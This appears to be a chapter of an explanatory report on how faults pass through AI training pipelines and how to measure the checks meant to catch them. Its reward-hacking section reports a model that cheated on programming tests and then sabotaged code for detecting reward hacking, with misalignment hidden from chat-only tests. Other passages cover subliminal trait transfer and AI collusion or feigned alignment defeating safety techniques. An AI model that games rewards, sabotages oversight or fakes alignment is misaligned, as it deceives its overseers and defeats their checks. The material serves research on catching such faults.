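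A data fault can also disable a later check. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives the example of test questions that leak into the training data. The model's score rises because it has seen the questions before, and nothing in the training measurements distinguishes this from real improvement. The leak itself may do little harm to the model, but any other weakness those questions would have exposed can now go undetected too. To detect the leak, a team needs something from outside the contaminated material, such as questions it wrote after collecting the training data.

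### From one model to another

Developers often train one model on text written by another, because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. They can first filter out any text that mentions an unwanted trait, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that the second model can still pick up the trait. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers then often named the same animal as its favourite.

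Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. They put the instruction about the animal in the teacher's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. They did not give the student this instruction. They discarded every answer from the teacher that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples for each student. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and collected 100 answers to each.

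For wolves, the share of answers that contained the word rose from 8.9% before training to as much as 50.4%, when the student used the standard system prompt of Qwen, the model family in the main experiment. A person reading the data would have found only lists like "412, 533, 654". The filter worked as intended, but it checked the content of the examples, and the preference lay in small differences in which digits the teacher chose.

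Nief and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to find the mechanism. One group proposed that some words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so that making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they left out of the training the places in the data where the teacher and the student would have predicted different digits. That suggests a possible check, although a developer would need access to both models to run it.

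The students in the Qwen experiment did not retrain all their parameters. They used *LoRA*, a common, cheaper method that leaves the original model alone and learns a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

Here W₀ is a block of the model's original numbers, which stays fixed. B and A are two narrow blocks that training adjusts, α scales their addition to W₀, and the *rank* r determines how much the addition can hold. The wolf preference was strongest at a rank of 32 and much weaker at very low and very high ranks. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues retrained the whole model. They suggest that a small addition may not have room to learn the digit patterns separately, so it reproduces them by learning the teacher's preference, which then also affects answers about animals.

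The system prompt mattered almost as much. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned a wolf, for students at three different ranks.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own | Qwen's own | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen's own | None | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT's name in place of Qwen's | The same | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
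| ChatGPT's name in place of Qwen's | Qwen's own | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The last two rows describe the same students, which mention wolves in nearly every answer under one system prompt and almost never under another. A tester who used only the second prompt would conclude that training had reduced the students' preference for wolves. If the company then released the models with the first prompt, the preference would reappear.

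The title of the paper calls the effect an artifact, and Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile way to transmit behaviour. That seems right for their experiments, but LoRA is widely used, so an artifact of LoRA can still cause problems. It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to the original results, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish the details of the training service they used.

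Cloud and colleagues found the other important limit themselves. The effect disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A company that trains a new version of a model on text from the old version is therefore more exposed than one that buys text from an unrelated model. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher through a prompt gave a meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed for more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". The researchers then developed a stronger method. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that process both images and text, where it grows as the student trains on more of the teacher's data.

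Data other than numbers can also carry a bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) groups subliminal learning with several related effects under the name *covert influence*, in which a human reader or a language model judge can detect little or no trace of a bias in the training data. The row should therefore list "we filtered the data" as a check on content only, and should also record which model wrote the data and whether the new model is related to it.

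### From the reward to other behaviour

After a language model has learned from text, developers often train it further with a reward signal, which is only a proxy for what people want. Developers call it *reward hacking* when the model finds a way to raise the reward without doing the task well.

The usual measurements are unlikely to reveal this, because a successful cheat raises the reward. Bajaj cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the score kept rising with further training while answer quality, judged by a separate standard meant to represent human preference, began to fall. The separate measurement costs more, so according to Bajaj many teams skip it or save it for the end.

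MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mainly at the AI company Anthropic, planted a reward fault and followed it much further. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat at programming tasks. Then they trained it by trial and error on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In one cheat, the model's program exits early with the code that signals success, so the tests never run.

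The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. But around the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing programming tests. It cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time, even though none of the training tasks had rewarded sabotage.

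The researchers then tried a standard repair, safety training in which people's preferences determine the reward, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-style tests but still showed misalignment when it worked as an agent with software tools. A company that tested only conversations would have concluded that the repair had worked everywhere.

The reason is much the same as with the deleted rain scenes, which were missing from both the training data and the held-out test data. The safety training and the chat tests covered the same sort of situation, so a model that did well in one was almost certain to do well in the other. Good results in either were little evidence of how a model would behave when working on a codebase.

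Preventing the cheating stopped the problem, and so did using more varied situations in safety training. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer learning to associate cheating with being the kind of system that does bad things. The fault remained, but much less of its effect reached later stages.

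These figures are not a reliable estimate of what happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model about cheats and chose tasks where cheating was possible. A team that closes loopholes as it finds them might never reach the point where the bad behaviour spreads. But the experiment does show that a reward fault can cause harm that looks nothing like the fault itself. An analyst who wrote "the model passes programming tests dishonestly" in the effects column would have missed the more serious effect.

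Reward training can also damage qualities that no test of a single answer measures. A model may settle on a few kinds of answer that score well and stop producing others, even though each answer still looks good. Bajaj cites a case from a study of agent systems in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Teams can catch this only by comparing many answers with one another, which few do routinely.

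### Through the training code

A mistake in training code can be hard to see, since the program still finishes and produces a working model. Bajaj's main example comes from TRL, an open library from the company Hugging Face that many researchers use to train language models. The example concerns Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average.

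Two further parts of the method matter here. The first is a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this training. The code estimates the drift for every *token*, a word or piece of a word. The second is a correction for the age of the answers. A slightly older version of the model may have written them, so the code compares how likely each token is under the current and the older version:

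rₜ = π_current(token t) / π_old(token t)

A ratio of 2 means the current model is twice as likely to write that token. An optional setting multiplies the drift penalty by this ratio. According to Bajaj, each token's penalty should use that token's own ratio, but under one setting TRL used a single average for the whole answer. Training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) and reward looked normal. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the published description of a DeepSeek model.

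The code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* supports the central point. If the user chooses sequence-level sampling, the program calculates one ratio per answer and multiplies every token's penalty by it. But Bajaj's description differs in some details. Bajaj defines the ratio as a comparison with the reference model, whereas the code compares the current model with the older version that wrote the answers. Bajaj also uses an ordinary mean of the ratios, while the code averages their logarithms to get the geometric mean.

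Suppose an answer has two tokens with ratios of 2 and 0.5, and drift penalties of 0.4 and 0.1.

| Method | Calculation | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's own ratio | 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Bajaj's ordinary mean (1.25) | 0.5 × 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Geometric mean in the code (1) | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |

In this example the two ratios cancel out in the code, so the correction has no effect on the total. Nobody would notice this from the loss, because a loss of 0.5 is no more suspicious than one of 0.85.

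With TRL's usual settings for reusing answers, the problem is even better hidden. The model learns from each batch once, so the current and older versions are the same and every ratio equals exactly 1. Both methods then give the same loss, to the last digit. What differs is the *gradient*, the direction in which training adjusts the model. Writing kₜ for the drift penalty of token t, the correction adds one of these two terms to the gradient:

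- with each token's own ratio, Σ kₜ ∇log π(token t)
- with one ratio for the whole answer, k̄ Σ ∇log π(token t), where k̄ is the average of all the kₜ

If the first of two tokens has drifted by 0.4 and the second has not, the first method pushes against the first token with a weight of 0.4 and leaves the second alone. The other method pushes against both with a weight of 0.2, so the model also learns to avoid the second token, which had nothing wrong with it. A graph of the loss can't show this at that step because both methods give the same loss.

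The fault affects fewer people than Bajaj suggests. Bajaj writes that any GRPO run with sequence-level sampling would have had corrupted gradients before the fix. But Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the library's documentation, shows that by default the drift penalty and the correction are off and sampling works token by token, so a user had to change all three settings to trigger the problem. The amount of damage is also unknown. A biased gradient may ruin a model or make almost no difference, and Bajaj doesn't compare training results with and without the mistake.

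People disagree about which version is the mistake. Liger, another library that TRL can call for faster versions of the same calculations, used each token's own ratio. In a proposal on GitHub, a contributor called this the bug because it did not match TRL, and rewrote Liger to use one ratio per answer. If Bajaj is right, the proposal would copy TRL's fault into Liger.

According to the same proposal, Liger's automatic test missed the mismatch because it compared Liger's result with a reference calculation that also used each token's own ratio. The two results agreed, so the test passed. Whichever version is correct, a test can't show that a choice is wrong if its reference makes the same choice.

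A programmer could have checked for the TRL fault in minutes, without a training run, by calculating the penalty and gradient for a two-token answer by hand from DeepSeek's formula and comparing them with the program's output. Bajaj considers the fault impossible to detect from any measurement during training, which is plausible if "measurement" means loss, reward and test scores.

### Through retrieved documents and chains of agents

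Faults can also travel while a system is running. Many systems look up documents before they answer, or pass work from one language model to the next. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes a made-up fact as especially dangerous in such a system because no error signal goes with it. A program usually stops when it receives a corrupt file, but a model carries on when it receives a false sentence in good English. Confident wording makes this worse, because the people and programs that should check the sentence may not do so.

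Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the first link in such a chain in *ClashEval*. They collected more than 1,200 questions from six areas, including drug doses and Olympic records, and changed the answers in the accompanying documents, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. They gave the altered documents to six language models. When a model would have answered correctly without the document, it adopted the document's wrong answer more than 60% of the time.

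The further a figure was from the truth, the less likely the models were to accept it, and the effect was large. If the correct dose of a drug is 20 milligrams, a model might reject a document that gives 2,000 and fall back on what it learned in training, but a document that gives 30 has a much better chance of getting through. The models were also more easily misled when they had been less sure of their own answer. A model is therefore a weak check on its documents, and it is weakest against plausible errors on subjects it knows little about, which are the subjects on which a company is likely to add documents. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may resist errors better, but a system that always favored its training over its documents would be useless for anything recent.

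The outdated repair procedure in Pan and colleagues' maintenance example is a plausible-looking error. Its wording doesn't show that it is outdated, so a date check would catch it more reliably than a more capable model would.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied longer chains by planting errors in groups of agents that each do part of a task and exchange messages. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made mistakes or inserted mistakes directly into its messages. They tested six systems on four kinds of task, including programming and mathematics.

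The arrangement of the agents strongly affected how much performance fell. It fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two arrangements. The researchers also tried adding an inspector that reviewed messages, and letting agents challenge each other's work. In the best case, these defences let the systems recover from 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents had made, but an inspector can only help with errors it can recognise.

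These results measure only the end of the chain, so it is not entirely clear what happened in the middle. Suppose one agent plans a trip and a researcher changes a train's departure time in the plan from 9:10 to 9:40. If the final itinerary is still good, a later agent may have looked up the train and corrected the time, or the mistake may not have mattered because the traveller had an hour to spare. The itinerary would get the same score in both cases, although only the first shows that the system has a working check. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look for the planted error after every step and record whether it has gone, stayed, or led to new errors, such as a taxi booked for the wrong time.

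The comparison also needs many runs. Vinay cites work in which repeated runs of the same multi-step reasoning tasks diverged by more than 20% to 30%. If the itinerary changes from run to run even without a planted error, a single bad itinerary from a run with a planted error is weak evidence that the error caused it.

Some systems select for errors as well as passing them on. A robot may use a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and choose the plan with the best predicted result, even if the prediction is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works on such systems and follows errors through six stages, from observations to updates. In its example, a robot loses track of an obstacle that is temporarily hidden. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in execution leaves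 too little time to stop.

One reason for the amplification is that errors accumulate when the model predicts each step from its own earlier predictions. The other is that the planner chooses the route with the best prediction, which favors routes that look safer than they are. Suppose a planner compares 100 routes, of which 99 have accurate predictions and one looks far safer than it is. A random choice would pick the bad route one time in 100, but the planner may well pick it every time. Wang and colleagues add that the robot's new observations can feed back into later learning, so a fault that entered as a bad observation can return to the data stage and pass through the later stages again.

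### Passed on, amplified, weakened or masked

The cases fall into groups according to what happened to the fault between stages. "Weakened" here means that a later stage reduced the fault's effect but did not necessarily remove its cause. Some cases appear more than once because the same fault had different outcomes under different conditions.

| Outcome | Case | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on | Planted documents with a trigger phrase | More clean text did not dilute them, and ordinary tests lack the trigger |
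| Passed on | Test questions in the training data | The leak raised the score that should have revealed a problem |
| Passed on | Wolf preference, with LoRA and a matching system prompt | The filter examined content, not patterns of digits |
| Passed on | Single ratio per answer in TRL | Loss and reward had no independent calculation beside them |
| Passed on | Plausible error in a retrieved document | The model trusted the document over its own knowledge |
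| Amplified | Many data cascades | People kept building on the data for months or years |
| Amplified | Programming tasks that allowed cheating | Training rewarded the cheat, and bad behaviour spread to other tasks |
| Amplified | Over-optimistic prediction in a world model | The planner selected the most flattering prediction |
| Weakened | Wolf preference, with the whole model retrained | The student could learn the digits without the preference |
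| Weakened | Absurd error in a retrieved document | The model fell back on what it already knew |
| Weakened | Mistakes in a group of agents with an inspector | Another agent reviewed the messages |
| Weakened | Cheating that the researchers had declared acceptable | The model cheated as before but misbehaved less elsewhere |
| Masked | Misalignment after chat-style safety training | The training improved conversations, and the tests covered only those |
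| Masked | Wolf preference, under a different system prompt | The student saw different instructions in the test and in training |

In two of the amplified cases, an automatic process was searching for a high score and found the fault because the fault produced one. More training or a better planner would make this kind of fault worse, which is not true of an ordinary data error. An analyst can look for such cases in advance by asking, at each stage, whether anything is being optimised and whether a mistake could raise the score.

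The wolf preference appears under three headings because the training method and the system prompt differed, although each case began with the same sort of instruction to a teacher. An entry such as "a later test would find this" is therefore incomplete unless it states the test conditions, including the system prompt.

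## How is the share of faults caught at each stage measured?

Experiments like these show that a check can miss a fault, but not how often that happens in a particular company. To measure that, a team can use a grid like the one from software engineering to record the stage where each fault entered and the check that caught it, then calculate a few simple fractions from the totals. The hard part is accounting for faults that are never found.

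### Four rates from one table

- Detection rate of a check = faults it caught ÷ faults present when it ran
- Miss rate of a check = 1 − detection rate
- Containment at origin = faults caught at the stage that introduced them ÷ all faults introduced at that stage
- Escape rate of the whole process = faults that got past every check ÷ all faults

In the invented example below, a company's customer-service chatbot has 100 faults. Of these, 40 came from the data, 40 from the prompt, and 20 from deployment, when engineers connected the chatbot to the booking system. The company repaired each fault as soon as a check caught it. Every check missed the faults in the last column, which were found only when users complained.

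| Origin | Faults | Data check | Prompt review | Pre-release test | Monitoring | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 40 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Prompt | 40 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| Deployment | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 14 | 28 | 22 | 20 |

Each check runs on the faults that earlier checks missed, plus any new ones. The prompt review, for instance, ran on 24 leftover data faults and 40 prompt faults.

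| Check | Faults present | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Prompt review | 24 + 40 = 64 | 14 | 22% |
| Pre-release test | 64 − 14 = 50 | 28 | 56% |
| Monitoring | 22 + 20 = 42 | 22 | 52% |

The overall escape rate is 20%, but it is 10% for prompt faults, 20% for data faults and 40% for deployment faults, which only monitoring could have caught.

Containment at origin is 40% for data (16 of 40) and 30% for the prompt (12 of 40). For deployment it is zero, because the company has no check at that stage. If the company counted monitoring as part of deployment, the deployment figure would rise to 60% without any change in the work. Companies can therefore compare these figures only if they divide the lifecycle into the same stages.

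The prompt review caught 22% of the faults overall, but its rate was 30% for prompt faults and only 8% for data faults, and people who read instructions have little chance of noticing mislabelled examples. If nobody expected the reviewers to find data faults, the 22 they missed count as a gap rather than as escapes.

### The weakest check is not always the one to improve

Spending on monitoring could prevent more escapes than spending on the prompt review, even though the prompt review has the lowest detection rate. Suppose the company doubles the number of prompt faults it catches at the review, from 12 to 24. Later stages would have caught most of the extra 12 anyway. Of the 28 prompt faults that currently pass the review, only 4 reach the last column, so the improvement prevents about 12 × 4/28 = 1.7 escapes. Raising monitoring from 22 catches to 32 prevents 10 escapes, because no later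 stage would have caught those faults before they reached users.

The figure of 1.7 is based on the assumption that the extra 12 faults are a representative sample of the 28. The company's gain could be as low as zero, if the 12 are obvious faults that the later checks would have caught anyway, or as high as four, if they include all four faults that now escape.

However, this count gives every fault equal weight, whether it produces a spelling mistake or a wrong drug dose. It also leaves out when each fault is caught. Monitoring starts after release, so it catches faults only once they have reached users. In the example, 42 faults reach users. Better monitoring does not change that number, but better prompt review lowers it by about 4.3 (12 × 10/28). Improving prompt review is therefore the better choice for faults that do their damage on the first day.

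The table counts each fault once, however many customers it affects, but a team can estimate that number if it also records dates. Suppose the chatbot holds 2,000 conversations a day and 1% of them trigger a certain fault. If monitoring leads to a repair after 5 days, 100 customers will have received the wrong answer. If the company waits for a complaint and repairs the fault after 60 days, 1,200 will have.

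### Faults nobody has found

The rates above are exact only because the example fixes the total at 100 faults. If another 20 faults had passed through monitoring and lay dormant in the chatbot, monitoring's detection rate would be 22/62, or 35%, instead of 52%.

Counting only known faults also discourages companies from looking for more. A company that invites complaints and investigates them will find more faults that its checks missed, so its checks will look worse than those of a company that ignores its customers. A team can avoid this problem by planting a known number of faults or by comparing the results of two separate searches.

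### Planting faults on purpose

To measure a check with seeded faults, someone writes realistic faults, inserts them, keeps a private list of where they are, lets the check run as usual and then removes every seeded fault. The detection rate is the share of seeded faults that the check caught. This rate also gives a rough estimate of the total number of natural faults. If a review finds 45 of 60 seeded faults (75%) and 30 natural ones, there were probably about 40 natural faults.

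*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers catch errors in cancer treatment plans. A largely automatic system planned radiotherapy for 20 prostate patients, and the researchers deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong safety margin or both for five of them. Five medical physicists then reviewed the plans without knowing what the study was about. Four of the physicists noticed the wrong dose in the first ten plans, and three noticed it in the second ten.

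Two of the five physicists never commented on the margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three found all four but accepted only 13%, 31% and 63% of the plans with correct margins. The average detection rate was 60%, although each physicist caught either all of the errors or none. The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected every plan would have a perfect score. The seeded set therefore has to include cases without a fault, and the team should report the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

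A team measuring the share of faults caught also has to decide what counts as a catch. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, five radiation therapists looked for errors planted in scans and scored 87% on average. Four scored 100%. The fifth named every error aloud and clearly understood the danger but, distracted by the surroundings, approved all the scans and scored 33%. If the test had measured only whether reviewers noticed the errors, this therapist would also have scored 100%.

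Airports run the largest programme of this kind. A system called threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. The screener presses a button when something looks suspicious and learns at once whether the object was a planted picture. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared 1.2 million such events at a European airport with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

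Screeners who found more of the planted pictures also did better in the covert tests, so the pictures measure a relevant skill. But the screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the pictures. Earlier research found that about a third of the pictures at one airport looked unrealistic, and screeners may recognise pictures they have seen before. Seeded faults are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or for following one team over time, than for predicting how many real faults will get through.

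These measurements also take many repetitions. In the first half-year, 93 pictures per screener were enough to separate better from worse screeners with moderate reliability. By the last half-year, when almost everyone did well, the airport would have needed 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy pictures when the average approaches 90%.

Even covert tests can overstate the share of faults caught. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit of US airport screening, reports that the responsible agency found earlier results from one of its covert-testing programmes unreliable. Screeners had probably performed worse than the pass rates suggested.

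Medical laboratories have a similar system. US law requires them to analyse unknown specimens from an outside source unless they run only the simplest tests, according to *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services*. For rare inherited disorders, *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* found analytical sensitivities of 88% to 93%, depending on the test. Sensitivity for clinical interpretation was lower, at 82% to 91%, and laboratories did worse when the signs were subtle.

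The laboratories usually know which specimens are tests. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how some analyse a test specimen several times and report the average, although they would analyse a patient's sample once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work to concentrate on the test. *Blind testing in firearms* raises the same concern about forensic analysts. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore disguises test cases as ordinary casework in six of its sections (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). This tests the whole route that evidence takes through the laboratory. Some researchers have proposed testing AI companies in a similar way, by planting faults inside them.

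### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a check catches all 60 seeded faults. Its miss rate may still be above zero, because a check that misses one fault in fifty could easily get through 60 without a mistake. To find the largest plausible miss rate m, the team asks which value would make a perfect score only 5% likely:

(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If a stage misses none of 60 seeded faults, the team can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 5%. When there are no misses, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of seeded faults, so a team needs about 300 to show a miss rate below 1%. One miss among the 60 raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%.

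The calculation assumes that the seeds are independent draws from the kinds of fault the team cares about. Sixty rewordings of the same wrong refund rule are closer to one test than to 60. The calculation also assumes that the seeds are as hard to find as natural faults and that the check works as it normally does. If all the seeds are easy to find, adding more would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

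### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture-recapture estimates the number of faults without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. In software, two teams search the same system separately and compare the faults they found.

Suppose team A finds 24 faults and team B finds 20, with 12 on both lists. Team B found half of the faults that A had found. If B is equally good at finding the others, its 20 faults are also half of the total, which must be about 40:

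N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

The two lists together contain 32 different faults, so about 8 remain undetected. The Chapman estimate, a common correction for small samples, gives a total of (25 × 21 / 13) − 1 = 39.4 faults. The uncertainty is large. An approximate 95% range runs from the 32 known faults to about 48, so anywhere from 0 to about 16 could remain undetected.

The estimate also depends on assumptions that often fail. The teams must not influence each other, and the system must stay the same between searches. The simplest formula also assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. In an extreme case, both teams find the same 20 obvious faults and neither can detect 20 others, so the formula gives an estimate of 20 and the teams wrongly conclude that none remain. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that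 allow for faults of different difficulty and testers of different ability. These versions need more than two searches, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors for suitable estimates.

Someone must also decide whether two reports describe the same fault. "The chatbot is wrong about refunds" and "the chatbot cites an old policy" may describe one fault or two. If two of the 12 matches in the example were mistaken, the estimate would rise from 40 to 48. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses this problem and traces the method's use in software to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs. They did not know the true number of faults either, so they could not use the reviews to check the estimates.

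Many organisations already have suitable data, because they carry out the same check twice. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, used two successive reviews of radiotherapy plans to replace the guessed detection ratings in an FMEA. The first review caught 8 dose-calculation errors, and the second caught 2 that the first had missed. If both reviews have the same detection rate d, and N errors were present, then N × d = 8 and (N − 8) × d = 2. Solving these equations gives:

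d = 1 − 2/8 = 75%, and N = 8² / (8 − 2) ≈ 11

About one error therefore got past both reviews. With such small numbers, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the second review had caught 4 errors, the detection rate would be 50% and the total 16. The assumption that both reviews have the same detection rate is also doubtful, because people may be less careful the second time and the remaining errors may be harder to find. Either would lower the second count and make the reviews look more effective than they are.

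### When two checks miss the same fault

The two automatic reviewers of tool calls, which each missed 10%, would jointly miss 1% only if their mistakes were unrelated. The usual advice to add layers of defence relies on the same multiplication, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. For checks that share mistakes, the calculation needs one more term, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) set out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

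P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The correlation ρ is 0 if a miss by one check gives no information about whether the other will miss. For checks with equal miss rates, it is 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. If each check misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.5, the share missed by both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

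| Correlation | Faults that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column shows how well the second check does on the faults that reach it. The check catches 90% of faults in general, but fewer than half of those that reach it when the correlation is 0.5.

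The detection rates in the chatbot example don't have this problem, since each one covers only the faults that earlier checks missed. The error arises when a team multiplies rates from separate tests, such as the one in a supplier's brochure.

When there are many layers, the chance that all of them fail depends heavily on whether their failures are correlated. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

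Their paper, from October 2025, asks which of these cases is closer to the truth for *alignment techniques*, methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. They judged seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- a model starts to feign good behaviour early in its training
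- AI systems collude
- training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere
- judging work is no easier than doing it
- good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Ability jumps, feigned behaviour, narrow training, hard judging, dangerous carry-over |
| Training on an AI's ratings | The same five, and collusion |
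| Training a strong model under a weaker supervisor | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate between AI systems before a human judge | Ability jumps, collusion, narrow training, hard judging, dangerous carry-over; cost unclear |
| Adjusting a model's internal representations | Feigned behaviour, dangerous carry-over |
| "Scientist AI", which explains but pursues no goals | Cost; ability jumps and collusion unclear |
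| Iterated amplification, in which a person splits tasks among weaker AI systems | Cost, dangerous carry-over |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is risky. They suggest combining debate with adjustments to internal representations because the two have mostly different weaknesses.

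The table does not provide a value for ρ because it records only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail. Two techniques could share five conditions that almost never occur and still fail independently most of the time. Some entries are also debatable. The table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to feigned behaviour or collusion, although Dung and Mai write that systems trained this way may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory, and it leaves out safety evaluations and monitoring. A team doing a stage-by-stage analysis can still use the method by listing the conditions that would defeat each of its own checks and seeing which ones recur.

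### Why AI checks share mistakes

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's finding that programs people wrote independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues later saw the same pattern in programs written by twelve AI models. A majority vote among five programs brought less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

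Language models have even more in common than programmers do, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

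Using models from different suppliers also doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A team that bought one to check the other would have gained almost no independent check.

Using more models helps less than the number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

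n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven. Difficult items explained only a small part of this overlap in errors. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391).

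Other panels give similar results. Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes when judgments were scored only as right or wrong. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes, and their errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. That panel still did better than each of its members, whereas Kohli's did no better than its best member.

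It is less clear how much a team gains by mixing model families. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and also used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. They conclude that the accuracy of each model matters more.

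That conclusion depends partly on how inaccurate the individual judges were. For two checks that each miss only 10%, the same drop in correlation would cut joint misses by about a fifth, from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the model from the other family missed 15%, the gain would disappear. A check from a different family is therefore worth choosing only if it is about as accurate as the one it would replace.

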